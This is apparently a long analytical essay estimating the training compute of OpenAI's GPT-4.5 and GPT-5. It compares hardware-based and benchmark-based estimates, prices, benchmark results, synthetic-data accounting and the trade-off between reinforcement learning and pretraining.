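The 80% range is 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 7 to 22 times GPT-4's compute. Its ends come from dividing and multiplying the middle value of 2.7 × 10²⁶ by e to the power 0.55, which is about 1.7. The range would be narrower still if larger clusters finished a planned amount of training in fewer days, as one would expect.

The calculation assumes that utilization averaged 40% over the whole run. That may be too high, because the run began badly, and in the early weeks the tracker's estimate was that it would take two years. At 30%, the middle value falls to 2.0 × 10²⁶, slightly under ten times GPT-4. The estimate could also be too low, because the run used several clusters. Epoch AI's count includes separate buildings in Goodyear but would miss chips at any other sites. There is also no public confirmation that the whole Goodyear site was used only for GPT-4.5.

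Reported costs allow a rough check. Seetharaman's article put the cost of a six-month training run at about half a billion dollars, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* says was based on public and private estimates. At $2 per H100-hour, the market rate that Epoch AI cites, that buys 250 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, these perform 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 17 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's later article on GPT-5 uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining as an illustration, which at the same price and utilization gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 7 times GPT-4's compute. A note to that article gives the expected cost as somewhat below the $500 million of xAI's Grok 4. These costs are estimates and may be based on the same rumours about the number of chips and months of training, so they add little independent support.

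### Why other estimates differ

Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, used the same method with slightly different inputs and estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, close to the middle value above. He assumed 100,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilization, which combines the top of Epoch AI's range for the number of chips with the bottom of its range for training days.

Nesov's alternative figure of 6 × 10²⁶ assumes that OpenAI trained in the 8-bit format FP8, at about twice the 16-bit speed. The blog post *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement* points out the basis for this idea, a speaker's mention of low-precision training in OpenAI's launch video. The video doesn't establish that the whole run used FP8, and developers who train in 8 bits usually keep some calculations at higher precision. The doubling also makes comparison with GPT-4 harder, because the A100s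 that reportedly trained GPT-4 have no FP8 mode. A ratio of 29 would therefore compare lower-precision operations with higher-precision ones. Measured by chip time, with every H100 rated at its 16-bit speed, the ratio is still about 14.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives a much lower estimate for GPT-4.5 of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the figure for GPT-4, and marks the entry as low-precision. The estimate is based on benchmark scores and uses no information about the actual training run, so it reflects how well GPT-4.5 performed compared with other models of its time.

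Benchmark-based estimates are usually too high for a new model, but this one is about a quarter of what the hardware suggests. If the hardware estimate is right, GPT-4.5 scored lower on those benchmarks than the reference models would predict for its compute. The shortage of data that OpenAI's staff described could be one reason. Another possible reason for the low estimate is that the method had little evidence to draw on at this scale. The largest model that Epoch AI lists in its accuracy test, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a figure for GPT-4.5 requires extending the curves beyond it. Scores near the top of a benchmark also rise slowly with compute, so a few points there make a large difference in estimated FLOP.

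tmychow's comparison shows how much depends on the choice of models and tests. He fitted scores against compute for eight text-only models of the Llama 3 family, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and extended the line to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5 scored on the line or above it. By that measure, its results correspond to at least 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about four times what Epoch AI inferred. Epoch AI used only reference models at least as efficient as Llama 3, so each score corresponds to less compute, and it took the median over a different set of benchmarks.

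The hardware estimate is the stronger evidence because it relies on things that directly determine FLOP. Its main weakness is the uncertain link between the Goodyear site and this run, though that link is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it trained the model on Microsoft's supercomputers. A fourfold error would be large for a benchmark estimate but within the 90% range that Epoch AI found when it tested the method, so the two methods don't strictly contradict each other. Epoch AI doesn't seem to treat the low figure as its best guess. In the same list, it gives GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which it puts at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as examples of "next-generation" compute scale.

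| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | Evidence | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list | benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| Epoch AI's ranges, both low ends | chips and days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6 |
| Epoch AI's ranges, middle | chips and days | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 13 |
| Nesov, 16-bit | chips and days | 3 × 10²⁶ | 14 |
| Epoch AI's ranges, both high ends | chips and days | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 27 |
| Nesov, 8-bit | chips and days | 6 × 10²⁶ | 29 |

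Estimates of the model's size add almost no evidence about its training compute. Lambert (2025), in *GPT-4.5: "Not a frontier model"?*, suggested that five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its data would explain a tenfold increase in compute. He stressed that he had no leaked information, and he took the factor of ten from other people's estimates. He also guessed that the model had 600 billion active parameters, but with 26 trillion tokens, twice GPT-4's reported number, the formula gives only 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4.5 times GPT-4's compute. A tenfold increase with that many tokens would need about 1.3 trillion active parameters.

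### Results, price and withdrawal

In its launch post, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model set to its highest effort:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
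| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. The gains were largest in science, mathematics and factual recall, and small on MMMLU, where GPT-4o already scored above 80%. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.5 also beat o1, which scored 47%. It gave false answers 37% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the type of question.

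GPT-4.5 scored well below o3-mini in mathematics and on SWE-bench, where step-by-step reasoning helps most. In the original system card, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4.5 also performed below o1 and o3-mini on most of its tests for dangerous capabilities. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 and placed it between GPT-4o and o1. That version had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about half an hour.

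Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, so GPT-4.5 was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times for output. Lambert pointed out that the original GPT-4 had also been expensive, at $30 and $60 for its basic version in 2023. GPT-4.5 cost two and a half times as much and ran on newer, more efficient chips, which suggests a considerably larger model. However, prices include a profit margin that outsiders don't know.

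When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it warned that it might not keep the model in its API, the service developers use to build on its models, because GPT-4.5 took so much compute to run. In mid-April 2025, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API and offered developers GPT-4.1 instead, at $2 and $8 per million tokens. API access to GPT-4.5 ended in July.

### Whether it disappointed

Altman had tried to lower expectations by telling users that GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and wouldn't crush benchmarks (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*). Many people were disappointed anyway. By February 2025, customers could get better mathematics and coding from o3-mini, which tmychow describes as 50 times cheaper. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and that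 this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. OpenAI had also advertised GPT-4.5's writing as a strength, but in polls run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, most people preferred texts by the latest GPT-4o, according to Lambert.

People at OpenAI were more positive. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025) in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* that GPT-4.5 was proof "that we can continue the scaling paradigm". In the April conversation, the staff said that users had liked the model much more than the staff had expected.

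tmychow argues that critics compared GPT-4.5 with the wrong models. GPT-4 had followed GPT-3.5 directly, so everyone saw the whole improvement at once. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, many versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models, and each took away part of the surprise. Someone who wants to know what ten times the pretraining compute achieved should, in his view, compare GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4. On that comparison the gain was as large as the Llama 3 models would lead one to expect, or larger.

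He is right that the smaller releases hid the progress since 2023, but his comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute either, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of improvements in OpenAI's post-training. GPT-4o is in one respect the better baseline, because it is closer in time and OpenAI trained it with more similar methods. It took somewhere between half and two and a half times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored 18 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and 7 points higher on SWE-bench, which is real progress, but its price was 15 to 30 times as high.

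The newest versions of GPT-4o are a poor baseline for another reason. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained them partly on GPT-4.5's answers, a technique called distillation that transfers some of a large model's abilities to a smaller one. He thinks GPT-4.5 finished training long before its release and that OpenAI had been using it internally. Its knowledge cutoff is October 2023. If he is right, some of the gains from the large training run reached users through a cheaper model, and Karpathy's polls compared GPT-4.5 with a model trained partly on its answers.

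## How much compute GPT-5 used, August 2025

Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2.4 times GPT-4's and a little under a fifth of the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. The estimate relies more on assumption than measurement because outsiders have no chip count, run length or model size for GPT-5. They had a leak for GPT-4 and satellite images of a likely data centre for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, though the evidence is also consistent with a figure two or three times Epoch AI's.

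### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, according to its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), which gives no number of chips, parameters or tokens. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, training methods and data as undisclosed, apart from broad categories of data such as web content, licensed data and generated text. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for its base models in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), but the chart shows dates and no FLOP, as Raschka (2026) pointed out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

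GPT-5 was also several models under one name. In ChatGPT, it consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picked between them based on the question's difficulty and the user's wishes. Mini versions took over when a user reached the usage limit. In the API, developers could choose from three sizes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the largest, gpt-5, was the reasoning model that gave ChatGPT its best results, and the fast model was available separately.

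Estimates of GPT-5's compute normally refer to the main reasoning model. OpenAI has not said whether the fast model and the reasoning model were trained from the same base model. If they were, the compute used for pretraining counts in full toward each model's total, although OpenAI only had to do the pretraining once.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI assumed a size for the pretraining run and added RL as a percentage of it:

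total = pretraining × (1 + RL share)

Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's training compute by assuming that reinforcement learning (RL) used between 10% and 200% as much compute as pre-training. Its median estimate of the total was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it judged that the true total was probably below 10²⁶ FLOP.

If RL used 45% as much compute as pretraining, the midpoint of the 10% to 200% range on a logarithmic scale (√(0.1 × 2) ≈ 0.45), a total of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies a pretraining run of about 3.5 × 10²⁵. This is inside Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵. With that pretraining run, an RL share of 10% gives a total of 3.9 × 10²⁵, and a share of 200% gives 1.05 × 10²⁶. Even the top of the RL range therefore puts GPT-5 only slightly above 10²⁶, unless the pretraining run was larger than assumed.

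The RL range is so wide because RL compute was growing quickly. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI released the first preview of o1 in September 2024, 11 months before GPT-5. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, the middle of the range Epoch AI found for reasoning training, it would multiply by about 560 over those 11 months, going from 1% of pretraining compute to 560%. Developers would soon run short of tasks to train on at that rate, but it makes a share of 200% seem less extreme.

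GPT-5 would have needed far more RL than that to catch up with GPT-4.5. If its pretraining used 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, reaching GPT-4.5's middle estimate of 2.7 × 10²⁶ would have taken another 2.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP of RL, or 670% of the pretraining compute. At 10% utilization, 100,000 H100s would have needed nine months to do this. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in the interview with Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025, but it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments.

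A rough calculation gives about a 4% chance that GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5, and about a one in five chance that it exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The calculation uses the same bell curves on a logarithmic scale that gave GPT-4.5's range. It assumes that the pretraining figure of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is as uncertain as Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o, and that 10% and 200% are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the RL share. The 4% result agrees with Epoch AI's wording that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more.

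The 4% depends on the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list of large models has a benchmark-based figure for GPT-4.5 of 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is only 1.3 times GPT-5's median and so is weak evidence about which model used more. The 4% also assumes that GPT-5's pretraining run was about the size of GPT-4o's, and this is the point most open to dispute. Outsiders can also overestimate compute. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high.

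### Price, speed and knowledge cutoff

OpenAI charged developers $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5. GPT-4.5 had cost 60 times as much for input and 15 times as much for output. GPT-5's input price was half of GPT-4o's, and its output price was the same. Judging by these prices, GPT-5 seems to be about as large as GPT-4o and much smaller than GPT-4.5.

However, price puts only a loose limit on the model's size. Reading a token takes one forward pass, which uses about two FLOP per active parameter, so a model with a trillion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to read a million tokens. An H100 running in FP8 at 60% utilization, which is plausible for reading long inputs, would take about 28 minutes and cost $0.93 at $2 an hour. OpenAI could have charged $1.25 per million input tokens without a loss on a model with several times GPT-4's reported 280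 billion active parameters.

Output is harder to supply cheaply, because the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory for every new token. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* gives GPT-5's speed as 122 tokens per second, or 8.2 milliseconds per token. A server with eight H100s can read about 27 terabytes per second from memory, or 220 gigabytes in that time. That is 220 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or 440 billion at 4 bits. In a mixture-of-experts model, users served at once need different experts, so the chips read most of the total parameters, not just the active ones.

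Taken at face value, this would mean GPT-5 is far smaller than GPT-4, which reportedly has 1.8 trillion total parameters. But OpenAI could get around the limit by spreading the model over more chips, each reading its own part. It could also have a small model draft several tokens and the large one check them in a single pass. Nvidia's newer systems link 72 chips in one rack and read memory about 20 times as fast as the eight-chip server, though they only began to arrive in large numbers around the middle of 2025. Speed and price together make a model of GPT-4.5's size unlikely, but they are consistent with anything from well under 100 billion active parameters to several hundred billion.

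GPT-5's knowledge cutoff is September 30, 2024, and the cutoff for the mini and nano versions is May 30, 2024. GPT-4.5's is October 2023. If OpenAI made GPT-5 by adding more RL to GPT-4.5, it must first have trained the old base model further on newer text. The ten months between GPT-5's cutoff and its release were long enough for a new pretraining run followed by RL.

It is unclear whether OpenAI trained a new base model for GPT-5. Some outsiders have tested how well OpenAI's models recall facts from particular months, and think GPT-5 began from the same base model as GPT-4.1 or even GPT-4o, with newer text added. Others expect a new base model simply because 15 months passed between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The answer has a limited effect on the compute estimate, because a reused base model's pretraining compute still counts toward GPT-5's total. If that model was GPT-4o's, the range is again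 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The SemiAnalysis report

In November 2025, SemiAnalysis, the firm that had published the details of GPT-4, wrote that the last new frontier model OpenAI had successfully pretrained at full scale and then "broadly deployed" was GPT-4o, in May 2024. Its article on Google's AI chips, *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), contrasted this with Google's record, arguing that pretraining is still the hardest test of AI hardware and that Google's chips had passed it with Gemini 3.

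The SemiAnalysis sentence can be true even though OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5 at a larger scale than anything before and released it nine months after GPT-4o. The sentence's qualifiers can exclude GPT-4.5 as a model that was completed but never broadly deployed. OpenAI at first described it as "not a frontier model" and withdrew it from its API within five months.

That exemption does not apply to GPT-5, because OpenAI made it the default for every ChatGPT user. If the report is right, GPT-5 came either from an older base model or from a new pretraining run that SemiAnalysis would not call full-scale. Both possibilities fit Epoch AI's assumption that GPT-5's pretraining run was about the size of GPT-4o's.

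Patel and colleagues give no source or compute figure for the remark, and they don't define "full-scale". Their firm's record on GPT-4 is a reason to take the remark seriously, but it is an aside in an article about another company's hardware, and its three qualifiers ("successful", "full-scale" and "broadly deployed") make it hard to disprove. OpenAI does not appear to have responded to it publicly.

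### A small model trained on far more text

Vladimir Nesov, whose estimate for GPT-4.5 agrees with the hardware evidence, objects to inferring low training compute from a low price. The cost of running a model depends on its size, while its training compute depends on its size multiplied by the number of training tokens. A developer can therefore use an enormous amount of compute on a small model that is cheap to run, by training it on far more text.

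His calculation starts from the best balance between size and text. For any amount of compute, there is a number of parameters and a number of tokens that together give the lowest loss. Llama 3.1 405B, in which every parameter is active, learned from about 40 tokens per parameter. Nesov assumes that a mixture-of-experts model with one eighth of its parameters active needs three times as many, or 120 tokens per active parameter. If N is the number of active parameters, the usual formula becomes:

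training compute = 6 × N × 120N = 720 × N²

For 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Nesov considers typical of the systems available in 2023, this gives about 260 billion active parameters, 2 trillion total parameters and 31 trillion training tokens. OpenAI could plausibly sell a model of this size at GPT-5's price. If OpenAI trained a model of the same size on ten times as many tokens, it would cost no more to run, but its pretraining would take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times Epoch AI's median estimate for all of GPT-5's training and nearly twice the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

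OpenAI had the hardware for such a run. At 40% utilization in FP8, it would take 175 million H100-hours, or about 73 days on 100,000 H100s. Nesov then supposes that RL took the same amount of chip time. Because RL uses chips less efficiently, he counts it as about a quarter as many FLOP, so the total would be around 6 × 10²⁶. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the 350 million chip-hours would cost $700 million to $1 billion.

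Part of this lead over GPT-4.5 comes from the number format. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 assumes 16-bit training and corresponds to about 190 million H100-hours, slightly more than Nesov's estimate for GPT-5's pretraining run. Measured in chip time, the two pretraining runs would be about equal, and GPT-5 would be ahead only because of its RL.

Developers have good reason to train a small model for longer than the best balance of parameters and tokens suggests, because a smaller model uses less compute for each answer. OpenAI was about to serve GPT-5 to some 700 million people a week, the number Altman gave in the launch stream, according to Coconote's transcript, *GPT-5 Launch Summary*. With so many users, the compute saved on answers soon outweighs the extra compute spent on training, even though the training is less efficient. With 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same formula gives a best balance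 of about 830 billion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens.

The weak point is that the run needs 310 trillion tokens of text, 24 times GPT-4's reported 13 trillion, which Nesov himself calls unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, but developers filter out much of it, including spam and duplicates. Models can learn from the same text about five times with little loss, so OpenAI would have needed 62 trillion different tokens worth training on. That is not absurd, since one outside guess is that the web contains at least 50 trillion. But it fits poorly with what OpenAI staff said in April 2025, that after GPT-4.5 they were short of data more than compute.

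Nesov's best evidence that OpenAI trains on this much text is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released the same week as GPT-5. OpenAI reported that its training took 2.1 million H100-hours, which is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in FP8 at 40% utilization. The model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, so the formula implies nearly 200 trillion tokens. The estimate halves if OpenAI trained it in BF16, and halves again if utilization was 20%, to about 50 trillion tokens, which is still almost four times what GPT-4 was reportedly trained on.

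How much text GPT-5 would have needed depends on its size:

| Active parameters | Tokens for 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining | Tokens for GPT-4.5's 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 330 trillion | 900 trillion |
| 100 billion | 170 trillion | 450 trillion |
| 250 billion | 67 trillion | 180 trillion |
| 600 billion | 28 trillion | 75 trillion |

If GPT-5 had 100 billion active parameters or fewer, no plausible dataset would have contained enough text for it to match GPT-4.5's training compute. With Nesov's figure of about 250 billion active parameters, GPT-5 could have passed 10²⁶ FLOP with 67 trillion tokens, an amount that gpt-oss-120b makes quite believable, but it would have needed 180 trillion to pass GPT-4.5. A moderate version of the objection therefore seriously challenges Epoch AI's judgement that GPT-5's total was below 10²⁶ FLOP, but casts less doubt on the ranking of GPT-5 below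 GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's spending doesn't show which estimate is right. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute for 2025 at about $9 billion. At $2 per H100-hour, with 40% utilization for pretraining and 10% for RL, Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 implies a cost of around $135 million, or 1.5% of that budget. Nesov's estimate implies about a tenth of the budget. The final training runs of all released models took 9.6% of R&D compute spending in 2024, so Nesov's figure would not have been unusual, although the 2025 budget also had to cover OpenAI's other models.

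The SemiAnalysis report is evidence against Nesov's version, because 73 days on 100,000 H100s would surely count as a full-scale pretraining run. Nesov presents the calculation as a possibility, not his best guess, and agrees that the evidence suggests a small model. He is right that the price is weak evidence of how long OpenAI trained it.

### Compute spent on writing the training data

At the launch, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the company had used its earlier reasoning model o3 to write a "synthetic curriculum" for GPT-5, meant to teach it complex topics better than raw web text could. The remark is in Coconote's transcript. *Release of GPT-5* (2025), an announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, lists Bubeck among the presenters. OpenAI did not say how much of the training data o3 wrote.

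Some of the compute behind GPT-5's abilities therefore went into another model. Epoch AI asks whether a smaller model's training compute should include that of a larger model that generated data for it, but doesn't answer. Training compute usually means the FLOP used in the final training run, which excludes the larger model's compute.

Adding only the compute that o3 used to generate tokens for GPT-5 would change the total little. If o3 has 100 billion active parameters and generated 10 trillion tokens, it used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two FLOP per parameter per token. That is 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5. If OpenAI discarded nine more tokens for every one of these it kept, generation would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is not negligible but still leaves the total well below GPT-4.5's.

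Counting the training of the teacher model, o3, raises the total more. If o3's base model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, doubling that as a generous allowance for reasoning training gives 10²⁶ FLOP. Adding this would bring GPT-5's total to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the low end of GPT-4.5's range. This may count some compute twice, because if o3 and GPT-5 share a base model, GPT-5's figure already includes that model's pretraining.

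The ranking flips if GPT-4.5 was one of the teachers. OpenAI has not said that it was, but it had the model available throughout GPT-5's development, and Lambert suspects that it had already used GPT-4.5's answers to improve GPT-4o. Each row below adds one item to GPT-5's own run:

| What counts besides GPT-5's own run | Added FLOP | GPT-5's total | Share of GPT-4.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 19% |
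| o3 writing 10 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 19% |
| All of o3's training, at a generous estimate | 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 56% |
| All of GPT-4.5's training, if it wrote data for GPT-5 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 119% |
| A fifth of GPT-4.5's training | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 39% |

The 119% follows from the counting rule and is not evidence about GPT-5. Under that rule, a model's total always exceeds its teacher's, even if the teacher wrote only one page of the model's training text. One way to avoid this, used in the last row, is to divide the teacher's compute among all the models that learned from it, here five. But outsiders don't know how many such models there were or how much each gained. The rule also has no natural stopping point, because o3 may have learned from text that earlier models wrote, and their compute would then have to count too.

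## Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute because extra post-training improved a model at far lower cost than extra pretraining. OpenAI could not yet do that post-training at GPT-4.5's scale, Epoch AI said, and its competitors left it no time to learn how. This explanation fits most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's chips and spending. But OpenAI saved little money on the final run relative to its budget, so the explanation depends mostly on the shortage of time.

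### The argument

Epoch AI's reasoning has three premises:

1. From about September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made post-training the better investment. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less because post-training was so much smaller.
2. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI could not apply these methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. They require many experiments and a large stock of good training tasks.
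3. OpenAI could not wait. Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023.

Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI took a smaller model and did as much post-training on it as it could manage by August 2025.

The efficiency of post-training does not alone explain why OpenAI chose a smaller model, because OpenAI could have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5 and had an even better model. But in RL the model has to attempt each task many times, so experiments on a model several times larger take several times as much compute and produce results more slowly. OpenAI could also have kept post-training the smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI believes OpenAI would have run out of tasks, or of time and compute for the experiments.

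The shortage of tasks is plausible. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to build most RL tasks from scratch, as Kourabi and Patel (2026) explain in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a SemiAnalysis article. Small companies sell copies of well-known websites for models to practise on, at about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Several million dollars is little for OpenAI, so the labour and time needed to build them matter more than the price. Automation helps, but most of the raw material is unusable. One public project began with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5%.

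Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in a post that Transformer quotes that reasoning still offered easy gains and that pretraining was on hold until those gains slowed.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers:

| Method | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning training, same performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

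Spending on post-training stays the same but achieves much more, so the developer can cut pretraining tenfold, and the total cost falls by a factor of 9.2. Starting from the first row, tripling post-training would cost another $4 million, while tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million. If both help equally, tripling post-training is a hundred times cheaper. The table leaves out the cost of experiments, which rose.

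### Where the tenfold saving comes from

The factor of ten goes back to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in the summer of 2025. It defines a compute-equivalent gain:

gain = pretraining compute needed to reach the reasoning model's score ÷ compute of the ordinary model

To get the highest estimate, Epoch AI applied its benchmark method to o1, using a curve for OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored as well as a model without reasoning training that had about nine times GPT-4o's compute, although o1's reasoning training had probably added little compute.

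Epoch AI repeated the exercise with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with about 10 in the middle. Because users can turn the newer model's extended thinking on or off, Epoch AI could also roughly separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking longer. The two contributed about equally, and since the effects multiply, a gain of 10 splits into two factors of about 3.2.

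Matching a $200 million pretraining run would take about $20 million of pretraining with extended thinking, but about $63 million without it. Part of the tenfold saving in training compute therefore depends on longer answers, each of which takes more compute to generate. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

The estimate has other weaknesses. Epoch AI had few data points, some test questions may have leaked into the models' training data, and it is uncertain which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on. o3, for example, may be based on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The estimate could also understate the gain, because later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute. The fitted curve therefore rises faster than compute alone would make it, and it assigns too little compute to o1's score.

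The gain also depends on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no benefit from reasoning. Scores barely improved on a test of identifying where photographs were taken and on one of creative writing, but they improved enormously in competition mathematics. RL works best where software can check the answer, and such tasks are more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the average gain in ordinary use is probably smaller.

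The middle estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is about eight times the 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP pretraining run implied by Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5. A tenfold gain would have closed that gap, and GPT-5 probably had much more RL than o1. But the estimated gain ranges from 1 to 100, which is too wide to confirm that this is why OpenAI could train GPT-5 on less compute.

### Why post-training could grow quickly only for a while

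Post-training was cheap to expand because it started from almost nothing. OpenAI increased it tenfold from o1 to o3, which came out four months later. If it began at 1% of pretraining compute and continued at that pace, the total would have developed like this:

| Months | Post-training as a share of pretraining | Total (pretraining = 1) | Growth of the total since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
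| 0 | 1% | 1.01 | |
| 4 | 10% | 1.10 | 1.09× |
| 8 | 100% | 2.00 | 1.8× |
| 12 | 1,000% | 11.0 | 5.5× |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute raises total training compute by 9%. The third multiplies the total by 5.5, and any further one multiplies it by nearly ten. At that stage pretraining no longer dominates the budget, so a developer can't keep scaling post-training this way without greatly increasing the total.

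Once post-training compute catches up with total training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, which Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts at about 4× a year. Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000-fold a year, so until then post-training gains on the total by a factor of 250 a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap closes in ln 100 ÷ ln 250 ≈ 0.83 years, or ten months, and a thousandfold gap closes in 15 months. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that the rapid growth could not last much more than another year, which is one reason it expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

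The 1% starting point is only roughly known because OpenAI has not published the share for o1, and the share varies widely among models with public details. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute for RL, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. Both were first trained on worked examples written by other reasoning models, so they may have needed less RL than a frontier model.

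Epoch AI used an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of pretraining, for DeepSeek-R1, whose scores are close to o1's. This was probably too high. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that the RL run for the related DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 H800-hours, 3.75% of the hours used for pretraining. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. If OpenAI also started near 4%, post-training would have caught up with pretraining in under six months instead of eight.

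### The objection that RL scales poorly

In October 2025, Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL yields little improvement for the compute it uses, and had looked efficient only because companies had used so little of it. His evidence came from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the compute used for RL training, and the other plots them against inference compute, which the model uses when it answers. Both charts show compute on a logarithmic scale.

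A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added about half as much to the score, so RL compute would need to grow 10,000-fold to match the improvement from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

The 10,000 figure is rounded. Extending the RL chart as a straight line gives about 4,300, while treating it as the middle of an S-curve gives 10,000. OpenAI's chart for o3 points to a similar slope, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

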